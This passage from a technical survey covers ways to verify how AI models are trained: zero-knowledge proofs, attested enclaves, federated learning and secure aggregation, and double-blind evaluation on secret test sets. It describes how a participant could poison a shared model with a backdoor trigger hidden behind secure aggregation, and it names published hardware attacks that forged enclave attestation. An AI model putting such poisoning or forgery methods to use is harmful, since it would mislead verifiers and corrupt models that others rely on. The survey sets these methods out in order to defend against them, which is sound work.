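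Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from forcing the processors to give identical results every time. An earlier estimate that they cite put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the cost of training. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They have measured some of the components, but nobody has built the whole system.

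The estimates also depend on the type of training. The proposal covers the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important for leading models. The proposal also excludes training spread over several data centres and traffic between processors inside one machine. If a developer splits individual layers across processors, as is common in large runs, the overhead would exceed 10% until someone writes faster software for that case.

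They list thirteen unsolved problems and say the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has demonstrated one, although zkDL and Kaizen both did so for 10 million weights in fixed-point arithmetic. The claim makes more sense for the floating-point proofs that their own design requires. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turned out to be impossible.

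### The assumption that the dataset is authentic

All of these proofs of training start from a commitment to a dataset, but none can show that the dataset is what the developer says it is. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that the committed data is authentic, exclude attacks in which the developer chooses or forges the dataset, and note that earlier work on proofs of training does the same.

A dishonest developer could exploit this without breaking any cryptography. It could crop each forbidden X-ray slightly and commit to the results as licensed images. It could also commit to artificial images generated by a model trained on the forbidden ones, or to examples that plant a backdoor. In each case the proof would be valid, because the developer would have trained on the committed data. Secrecy makes this cheating harder to detect than in replay, where the verifier usually sees at least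 some of the data and might recognise a copied image.

The hospital group can rule out much of this because it knows what its archive contains and can compute the commitment itself. The bank in Sharma's protocol is in a similar position, provided the gap between the two commitments is closed. Tan and colleagues suggest that trusted data sources or additional proofs could establish authenticity in other cases. But no single party knows what an authentic dataset of text from millions of websites should contain, and the signed records described earlier cover few such datasets.

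Proofs of fine-tuning also do not cover the original model's training, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes the public starting weights as given.

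## Attested hardware and what it proves about a training run

A developer can avoid the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof by training inside an enclave, where the chip keeps the memory encrypted. The chip then signs a report that contains hashes of the training program, the data and the finished weights. The verifier can check this report without repeating the training or seeing the data, but has to trust the company that made the chip.

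### From the chip to the signed report

Trust in attested hardware starts in the factory, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

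The chip creates a separate key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Administrators at the cloud provider that owns the machine see only encrypted data.

Recent Intel and AMD enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the training program. In the usual scheme, the hardware combines these hashes into a running value R:

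R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next layer))

The final value of R is the measurement. Software can add to R but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If an engineer adds a line to the training program that copies the X-rays to another server, the measurement changes.

The measurement covers the software but not the data, which arrives later. The training program itself therefore has to hash the dataset, the starting weights and the finished weights, then pass the hashes to the chip, which includes them in the signed report. Those hashes can be wrong if the training program is faulty or malicious.

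Remote attestation is the exchange in which a verifier requests and checks such a report. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip includes in the report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks:

1. The signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
2. The measurement matches a value that the verifier already trusts.
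3. The nonce is the one the verifier sent, so the developer cannot reuse a report from before it changed the software.

The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts, and the report includes the public key. A data owner who encrypts records with that key knows that only this enclave can read them. In the hospital case, the group would send its X-rays only after all the checks had passed. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* stresses that attestation does nothing for security if the reports are logged but never read.

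Training also needs GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer B200 have a protected mode in which the GPU signs its own report and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. The verifier checks both the GPU's report and the processor's.

### Reproducible builds and the layers nobody can inspect

A measurement is a hash, so the verifier needs to know which source code it corresponds to. Ordinary build tools often insert dates or folder names into a program, so two people who build the same source code can get different files with different hashes. A reproducible build leaves out such details, so everyone who builds the published code gets the same file. Someone other than the verifier can do the rebuilding. Trask and colleagues point out that a single independent rebuilder who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program.

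Somebody has to read the code, because an enclave gives a program that leaks data the same protection as one that doesn't. If the operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could change the software after the chip has signed the attestation report.

Fully reproducible builds are hard to achieve. When Trask and colleagues used a Google Cloud enclave to test a Google model on secret questions, the operating system's source code was public, but outsiders could not reproduce its builds because the process takes private signing keys as an input. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report, so the other parties had to trust Google more than the design intended.

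Nobody outside the vendor can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's microcode (its built-in instructions) and the firmware of its security processor, because both are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because every customer's chip runs the same layers, so a cloud operator cannot alter them to target one victim. The chip's signing key depends on the version of these layers, so a verifier can reject outdated versions.

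However, a case in a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk undermines this argument. In February 2025 Google found that AMD's chips used an insecure hash to check microcode updates, which made it possible to load malicious microcode on machines that run AMD's enclaves. An operator could have exploited the flaw to alter the lowest layer on a single machine.

### A hardware-backed bill of materials

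Most servers already contain a simpler security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It keeps running hashes in special registers and signs them, but it does not encrypt the computer's memory. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risks, and the startup Mithril Security used TPMs for a proof of concept called AICert. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe its output as a secure bill of materials. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the process works as follows:

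1. AICert rents a virtual machine. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the other software in a fixed image that anyone can audit.
2. AICert downloads the base model, the data and the settings, and records their hashes in a register reserved for inputs.
3. It fine-tunes the model.
4. It records the hashes of the outputs, including the finished weights.
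5. It requests a signed copy of all the registers and turns it into a certificate.

The certificate binds the finished weights to the training code, procedure and data, and to the amount of compute used. Mithril Security reports no slowdown during training, which is plausible because the hashing happens before and after the run.

The proof of concept covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data and ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its TPM was virtual and Microsoft provided the signed registers, so a verifier had to trust Microsoft as well. No third party had audited the system, and it did not yet use GPUs with a protected mode.

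Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, but the certificate alone cannot show this. They acknowledge that the project did not address detecting poisoned data, and Mithril Security lists as a limitation that someone has to inspect the training code and data. Like other proofs of fine-tuning, the certificate does not cover the base model's training.

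### Attesting data preparation, training and fine-tuning

Later systems run the work inside enclaves and cover more of a model's life. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs, 2025) attests each step from data preparation to deployment. The signed record for each step contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to the raw data. A transparency log stores the records. In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to the time needed to fine-tune BERT, a small language model. But the enclave protected only the main processor, so a dishonest operator could still have tampered with work on a GPU.

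*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produces attestation reports using an Intel enclave and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Each report covers one operation, such as preparing data, training, fine-tuning or testing, and contains hashes of all its inputs and outputs.

Large datasets do not fit in the enclave's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record after it is hashed but before it is used. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so it combines the hashes by multiplying them modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, with the prime 97 and records that hash to 5, 12 and 20, the product is 1,200, which leaves a remainder of 36. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, which prevents the operator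 from swapping records.

The hashing costs about 2.5 milliseconds per record, so its effect depends on how much other work each record needs:

- Preparing a hundredth of a collection of books took 379 seconds instead of 236.
- Training GPT-2, with 124 million weights, took 425 minutes instead of 401.
- Fine-tuning models with 4 to 8 billion weights by LoRA took about 2% longer at most.

When the dataset fitted in protected memory, one hash at the start was enough and added almost no time. These figures exclude the enclave's own overhead, because Chantasantitam and colleagues compared *PAL\*M* with the same work in an enclave without the hashing.

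### Checking ordinary GPUs from an enclave

Older GPUs, such as NVIDIA's A100, have no protected mode, and training entirely on an enclave's main processor is too slow. In tests by Jin and colleagues, even a small image model took about 30 times as long to train that way. Their scheme for checking fine-tuning services re-runs only sampled blocks in an enclave.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for verifying differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. The trainer caps each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has an incentive to leave it out while still claiming to protect privacy. In this system, ordinary GPUs do the heavy computation while an enclave supervises.

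The GPUs compute and cap the gradients. The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise, applies the update and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' results. This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified private training for language models, whereas training entirely in the enclave took eight to nine times as long.

Random checks can miss rare cheating, so Ge and colleagues rely on experiments to assess its effects. In these experiments, dishonest trainers who forged fewer than 50 updates gained little or no accuracy and leaked no measurable extra information about the training records. Ge and colleagues do not claim that this holds for every possible attack. The enclave also adds up the differences it finds and caps the total, to limit what a trainer can hide within the tolerance for rounding differences.

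### Many GPUs and very large models

When training uses several GPUs, the main overhead of protection comes from encrypting the traffic between them. In a common arrangement, each GPU trains on its own examples, and the GPUs then pass their gradients around a ring to add them up. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 4 × (n − 1) encryption or decryption operations per GPU for each exchange among n GPUs, which is 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. The largest version of GPT-2 needed 142 exchanges per update, or 1,704 operations on each of four GPUs.

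In tests by Lee and colleagues, a training update on four GPUs took on average 8.7 times as long as without protection. Bundling the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown for the largest GPT-2 from about 42 times to three. The researchers had to imitate the encryption with their own software because NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, so the slowdown may be smaller in a finished product.

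Protection slows training much less on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection. Protection added 10% to 13% to the training time, or 24% when most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the added time came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. The study did not test whether the protection withstands attack or measure how long attestation takes.

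Developers train the largest models on many machines because one doesn't have enough memory. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, and training needs room for gradients and optimiser state as well as the weights. Training across machines is fast when their GPUs can exchange data directly, but the protected mode blocks these transfers. The data has to pass through the main processors of both machines, over encrypted links that carry about 10 gigabytes a second. A new hardware standard could restore direct transfers, but the equipment that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

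With *PAL\*M*, each machine could attest its own share of the data and a verifier could multiply the resulting hashes together, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how to handle a machine that cheats. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers current enclaves generally unsuitable for practical large-scale training of models with several terabytes of weights.

### A few vendors and physical access

Every attested training run depends on a handful of companies. Intel and AMD make the main processors, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. Allen and colleagues describe the cloud services built on this hardware as collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. Trask and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. Their argument holds only if the chip's secrets stay inside it, but recent attacks have extracted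 them.

In December 2024 researchers published BadRAM, which used a memory module that misreported its size to defeat AMD's attestation. AMD responded with a firmware update. Two attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, placed a device between the processor and its memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that they exploited a design compromise made to keep up with the speed of memory. The chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, and they do not check whether someone has put back an old value. WireTap extracted the key that signs attestation reports for one of Intel's enclaves, and Battering RAM produced false attestation for AMD's.

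Those two attacks worked only on an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that works on the current type. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they took signing keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With such keys, they could run AI workloads without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

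A forum post on enclaves in blockchain networks, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. Intel cannot change its memory encryption through a microcode update, and AMD planned no firmware updates. According to the post, the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level.

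Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator. It is a serious gap when a regulator checks a developer's claim about training, because the developer may own the data centre. *Atlas* and *PAL\*M* exclude physical attacks too. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls for enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. It considers evidence from the hardware inside a data centre unlikely to be enough when a government controls the site, and suggests adding outside measurements such as power consumption.

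Unmitigated Risk's timeline also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights without physical access, by observing encrypted data.

### Enclaves compared with zero-knowledge proofs

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for training | 10–13% for about 40 billion weights on one machine | More than 1,000 times the training, even for 10 million weights, according to Ge and colleagues |
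| What the verifier trusts | The chip's maker, the measured software and the physical security of the machine | The mathematics, the equations and, in some systems, whoever generated the starting values |
| Who can see the data | The program in the enclave, but not necessarily the developer | The prover |
| Arithmetic | Ordinary floating-point numbers | Usually fixed-point numbers |
| Effect of one leaked key | Its holder can sign false reports about any run | Most proofs depend on no manufacturer's key |

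Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs and can hide the data from the developer, whereas a zero-knowledge prover has to see it. This would let the hospital group send its X-rays to an enclave that releases only the finished weights. Like a proof, attestation covers correctness but not quality, a limit that Bicakci stresses for AI-assisted grant decisions.

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves differ most when something goes wrong. A flaw in the equations of one zero-knowledge system affects only that system, and outsiders can find it by reading the equations. Some of these systems generate their starting values from a secret, and anyone who kept it could forge proofs. With enclaves, someone who has the key from a single chip anywhere in the world can sign a report about a training run that never took place. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only chips from a list of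 known machines, but then has to make sure that nobody tampers with those machines. Breaking into an enclave can also expose the data and weights inside it, while a false zero-knowledge proof does not by itself reveal the prover's secrets.

A leaked signing key also casts doubt on earlier reports, because a forger can use it to backdate new ones. Reports that the developer posted to a transparency log before the leak remain credible, if anyone knows when the leak happened. The doubt matters little for a chatbot's answer, since the company can generate and sign another, but a developer cannot easily repeat a training run that took months. If the developer also kept a training transcript, a verifier could replay samples of it.

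## Training on data from several organisations

The proofs and attestation reports described so far mostly concern one developer and one committed dataset, but often several organisations each hold part of the data. Three hospitals might each have too few X-rays to train a good tuberculosis model, and privacy law or rivalry may stop them from sharing the images. They can pool the images in a trust that licenses them to developers, keep their own images and exchange only model updates, or run a protected computation on all the images that releases only the finished model.

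| Arrangement | Who sees the raw data | What an outsider could verify | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trust and every licensed developer | That sampled parts of the training match the developer's record | A developer that also trains on other data |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each owner sees only its own | The adding-up of the updates, if the owners publish them in masked form | An owner that sends a harmful update |
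| Enclave | The program in the enclave | Which program ran, and on which hashes | An owner that supplies false data, or someone who breaks into the chip |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, unless the computing parties collude | Little, unless the parties add proofs | An owner that supplies false data, and in simpler protocols a computing party |

### Pooling the data in a trust

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national data trust, a legal body whose trustees manage data on the public's behalf. The trust would collect text and images from the web, along with data that people and companies transfer to it, and license them to commercial AI developers for a share of the developers' revenue. Some of the money could go to artists whose work helped train an image generator. The proposal also allows for separate trusts in fields such as health care.

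Developers can also collect web pages themselves, so the trust needs a way to check that a licensee trained on the trust's data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest three steps:

1. The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data. For example, it might add pages in which a nonsense phrase precedes a certain six-digit number. A model trained on those pages should complete the phrase correctly, while any other model would guess the number about once in a million attempts.
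2. The developer hands over its checkpoints. The trust tests whether the starting weights are random and replays selected segments, as in proof of learning.
3. The trust gives the hash of the final weights to the company that runs the developer's servers, and that company refuses to run a different model. If the developer has its own servers, the trust compares the running model's answers to unusual inputs with those of the weights it checked.

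Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone can hide such pairs from the developer and still have the model learn them. The pairs also show only that the trust's data were used somewhere in training, so a developer could add its own data and still pass the first step. Replay could expose the extra data, but it has the weaknesses of proof of learning described earlier and requires the developer to reveal its weights to the trust. Chan and colleagues see little that the trust could do if a developer keeps its weights private and runs its own servers.

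Every licensee receives a full copy of the data. The hidden pairs may help the trust trace a leaked copy, but only after the data have leaked. This risk may be tolerable for public web pages but is much harder to accept for patients' X-rays.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay with their owners and the model travels. One round works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current weights W to every hospital.
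2. Hospital i trains the model on its own records for a while, which gives the weights Wᵢ.
3. The hospital sends back its update, Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the weights:

W_new = W + Σ (nᵢ ÷ n)·Δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of records at hospital i and n is the total, so hospitals with more records have more influence. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

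The process can be very simple. *FedMann* describes a version that staff at the US Veterans Affairs health system and Boston Medical Center ran by hand, using a shared repository for the parameters. The resulting model predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would not receive recommended treatment.

Small hospitals tend to gain most from federated training. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) used the records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict who would die. They measured AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients at random and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly. Compared with training at each hospital alone, federated training raised the average AUC by 0.002 for logistic regression and by 0.06 for a small neural network. The substantial gains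 came mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

Five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) used the method to fine-tune OpenFold3, a more ambitious model that predicts how proteins bind to potential drugs, on 20,167 confidential structures. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the structures never left the companies, which exchanged only parameter updates. The new model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, compared with about a third for the original model and 40% for a rival open model. It also beat the versions that each company had fine-tuned alone. According to *Federated Network*, a page by Apheris, the company that runs the system, the work took less than ten weeks. Independent researchers cannot freely test the model, so they cannot confirm the scores.

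Apheris runs a hospital network on the same principle. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) reports that the network covers more than 50,000 patients. It also reports that a 2025 feasibility study used 512 MRI scans from three institutions to train a model that outlines the damage caused by multiple sclerosis.

Some medical studies described as federated only simulate federated training. In *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, one machine simulated the coordinator and both hospitals, and *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* used a retrospective simulation with data from four centres. Such studies can measure accuracy, but they do not test whether the method keeps data private or withstands a dishonest participant.

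### Masks that cancel out

Model updates can reveal the records used to compute them. If a model predicts w·x + b and a hospital trains it on a single record x, the gradient for b is the error e and the gradient for w is e·x. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the second by the first to get x. Large batches and networks make this harder but not impossible.

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing the individual ones. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 5, −2 and 9 units, and that all sums wrap around at 100. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

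| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +31 (shared with B), +58 (shared with C) | 94 |
| B | −2 | −31 (shared with A), +12 (shared with C) | 79 |
| C | 9 | −58 (shared with A), −12 (shared with B) | 39 |

The coordinator adds 94, 79 and 39 to get 212, which wraps around to 12. That is the correct total, 5 − 2 + 9, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The coordinator can't learn anything about A's update from the 94, since for any update, some pair of masks would turn it into 94.

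If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the masks 58 and 12 do not cancel and the total is useless. Practical protocols therefore make each participant split the secrets behind its masks among the others, so that if one drops out, enough of the others together can rebuild its masks.

The total also reveals information. Hospital A knows the total is 12 and its own update is 5, so B and C must have contributed 7 between them. If B and C share their updates with each other, they can calculate A's exactly. Masks therefore protect one phone among thousands much better than one hospital among three. Every participant also receives the shared model, and *DataGuard* (2026) cites research that extracted training data from finished models. Adding noise during training, as in the differentially private training described earlier, reduces this risk but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

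### Enclaves and multi-party computation

The hospitals could instead send encrypted X-rays to an enclave after checking its attestation report. Allen and colleagues consider this simpler than federated learning, where communication can take longer than computation and the model is less accurate than one trained on pooled data.

Google has made this switch for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the old system, phones computed gradients themselves and secure aggregation hid them from the server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data. Each upload is tied to a published policy that contains the training program. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the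 key service's software are in a public transparency log. Outsiders can therefore read the program and confirm that it adds the promised noise, whereas they could not check what ran on the server in the old system.

The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days for a Japanese language model, whereas the old one used 8.5 million phones over 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and met a privacy limit three times as strict as the previous model's. People typed just as fast with it. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, and much larger ones may need GPUs. Someone with physical access to the servers could try the attacks on enclaves described in the previous section.

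Multi-party computation replaces the trusted chip with several computers, each run by a different organisation. The data owners split every number into random shares, one for each computer. If sums wrap around at 100, a hospital might split 30 into 12, 55 and 63, which add up to 130 and wrap around to 30. Any two shares reveal nothing about the 30. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its shares of them.

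Multiplying x by y takes more work. The computers first need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, none of which any of them knows. They then jointly reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and use the formula

x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

With x = 3, y = 5, a = 7 and b = 4, the computers reveal d = −4 and e = 1, and the formula gives 28 − 16 + 7 − 4 = 15. Each computer calculates only its own share of the result.

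Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages, and comparing two secret numbers takes many more messages. Training consists of billions of such steps, so it is slow with this method. Homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers. It can slow training about fifteenfold, according to *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI for leukaemia.

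Multi-party computation also protects the data only if the computers' owners do not collude. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) consider it rarely realistic for one organisation to run several properly isolated servers. Three hospitals that distrust one another can meet this condition more easily, because each can run its own server.

### How secrecy protects a bad contribution

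Suppose hospital C wants the shared model to miss tuberculosis whenever an X-ray has a small mark in one corner. It trains on marked images with false labels and triples its update, so that averaging with the other two does not dilute it. A coordinator who could see each update would notice that C's was unusually large, but with secure aggregation the coordinator sees only the total. A and B cannot tell either, because neither knows what the other sent.

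*ByzSFL* (2025) describes the usual defences against hostile updates. The coordinator can cap the size of each update, reject updates that differ greatly from the others, or take the median change to each weight instead of the average. These defences require access to the individual updates, which secure aggregation encrypts or masks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but cannot stop participants from submitting malformed or hostile updates.

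An enclave avoids part of this conflict because the program inside can read and test every contribution before using it. Without an enclave, participants can attach zero-knowledge proofs to their hidden updates.

### Proving that an update is within limits

The most developed proofs show that an update is not too large. To prove that a secret whole number x lies between −B and B, the participant finds four whole numbers that satisfy

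B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

If B = 5 and x = 3, the four squares must add up to B² − x² = 16, so the participant can use 4², 0², 0² and 0². An honest participant can always find four such numbers, because every whole number from 0 upwards is a sum of four squares. If x = 6, the squares would have to add up to −11, which is impossible. But the proof uses arithmetic that wraps around, so −11 could pass for a large positive number. The participant must therefore also prove that all the numbers involved are small.

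Ma and colleagues built a secure aggregation system on this idea. Participants prove that each entry of their update and its overall length are within set limits, and the coordinator learns only the sum of the valid updates. For about 16,000 values, the proofs took roughly 15 seconds on one core of an Apple M4 chip, each participant sent 660 kilobytes, and each additional participant added about 15 milliseconds of server time. If these figures grew in proportion to the number of values, an update with 10 million values would take about two and a half hours to prove and more than 300 megabytes to send. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and treat large language models as out of scope.

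Their system also suits phones better than hospitals. It relies on a committee of 512 participants to decrypt the total, and it keeps updates private only if the server follows the protocol.

Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage a cheat can do in one round. If three hospitals have equal influence and each update can be at most B long, hospital C can move the average by at most B/3. But over 100 rounds, it could move the model by up to about 33B. A cheat can also avoid the work of training by re-sending old weights with a tiny change. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) therefore requires proof that the size of each update lies between a lower and an upper limit, and that the update changes the model's internal workings.

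### Proving that the coordinator filtered fairly

Size limits miss a harmful update of ordinary size, which a coordinator might find by comparing it with the others. But participants then have to trust the coordinator not to drop updates it dislikes. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, make this filtering publicly checkable:

1. Each participant publishes commitments to its update and sends the update itself to the coordinator.
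2. The coordinator adds up all the updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the sum.
3. It discards those below a fixed threshold and averages the rest.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it did all this correctly, without revealing the updates or which ones it discarded.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on three small classification tasks with 20 or 30 participants, up to 40% of them malicious. On average, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without attacks. In handwritten character recognition, the filter classified every participant correctly under five of the attacks. Against the sixth, which used updates optimised to evade such filters, it classified 91% of participants correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were. The proofs took minutes to generate and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store.

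The filter works because the coordinator sees every update in full, so the scheme gives up the secrecy that masks provide. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left this problem aside because it was too much to solve in the same study. The filter may also penalise an honest hospital whose patients are unusual. In *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, joint training improved a skin cancer model's performance by 63% on patients from Munich but lowered it slightly on patients from Cologne and Bonn, which suggests how much honest hospitals' data can differ. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that always splitting participants into two groups could exclude up to half of them even if all were honest, and offer an extra test for that case.

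Other systems test the accuracy of the model that each update produces. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), each participant commits to its model and proves its accuracy on a public test set. *SLVR* (2025) uses multi-party computation to test hidden updates on other participants' private validation data, which a cheating participant cannot study beforehand. It also limits the size of each update to a multiple of the median. Hospital C's sabotaged model could still pass both accuracy tests, because it would be accurate on every X-ray without the mark.

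### Proving where an update came from

A stronger proof would show that the update came from training on data the hospital committed to before the first round. It would prevent the hospital from inventing an update, skipping the training or switching data halfway through. This is the proof of training described earlier, applied to each hospital in each round. At the speed of Kaizen, one of the systems covered there, a hospital that trained on 100,000 X-rays once per round would need about 65 days to prove a single round, even for a small network.

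Running the training in an enclave at each hospital would be much faster. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which is designed to let the coordinator's enclave check what code ran in the participants' enclaves before accepting their updates. But each hospital would have physical access to the chip that attests to the code it ran.

*zkFL-Health* (2025), a protocol for medical AI, takes an approach that needs less computation. Each hospital signs a commitment to its update and sends the update to an enclave, which combines the hospitals' updates. The commitment does not show that the update is harmless. But if the model later turns out to have a backdoor, investigators could ask the hospitals to open their commitments, and no hospital could substitute a different update.

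Even a perfect proof of training does not show that the committed data is genuine. Signed data sources would help. Balan and colleagues note that some cameras could keep their signing keys in tamper-proof hardware. If X-ray scanners did the same, hospital C could prove that every image came from a real scanner. It would also have to prove any resizing done before training, as with a cropped photograph. But C could still take real X-rays with a small metal marker in the corner, and the scanner would sign them like any others. The signature also would not cover the diagnosis, because a radiologist adds it later.

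## Testing a secret model on secret questions

An evaluator who wants to test a closed model usually sends the questions to the developer's online service, where the developer can read them. In the hospital case, the evaluator's 2,000 X-rays would end up on the developer's servers, and the developer could train the next version of its model on them. If the evaluator instead ran the test on its own computers, the developer would have to trust it with the weights, the developer's most valuable asset. A zero-knowledge proof of the score would keep the weights secret, but the developer would still see the questions.

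In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions. The trials so far have run the test inside an enclave, which both sides check by remote attestation before they upload anything. Open models don't need this because an evaluator can download the weights.

For closed models, evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log the questions. Trask and colleagues accept that such promises have long kept test questions confidential. But stored questions could still end up in a later training run by mistake, without outsiders knowing. Some evaluators do receive weights, for instance to study a model's internal activity, but usually only if they have close ties to the developer. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the unprotected weights of a leading model just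 to keep a benchmark secret.

Some questions are also too sensitive to publish. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. The questions concern methods that could help someone make useful or dangerous materials. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so the company kept the questions private. Scale has tested about 30 leading models on them. Whenever a tester sends such questions to a closed model through its developer's service, the developer receives a copy.

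### How contamination changes a score

Test questions can end up in training data without anyone intending to cheat, because people post benchmark problems online and developers collect text from all over the web. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in 31 open models, using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, each divided into problems for training and problems for testing.

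The researchers had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each set and measured how well the models predicted the original and the reworded text. In one measurement, they cut each problem and its solution at five random points and checked whether the model reproduced the next five tokens exactly. A model that succeeds 38% of the time on the original wording but only 22% on the new wording has probably seen the originals.

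About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the practice problems. This is acceptable if the developer discloses it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but undisclosed training makes scores hard to compare. There was less evidence of training on the test problems. The clearest example was Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, which correctly continued 25 of the 5,000 MATH test problems wherever the researchers cut them off. Trask and colleagues later summarised the study as strong evidence of leakage in about half of the models, without clearly distinguishing practice problems from test problems.

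The method also can't always distinguish a model that trained on both the practice problems and the test problems from one that trained on neither, because it compares the model's familiarity with the two sets.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test mixed into the training text. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the score, but at about 100 copies it jumped from near zero to near the maximum.

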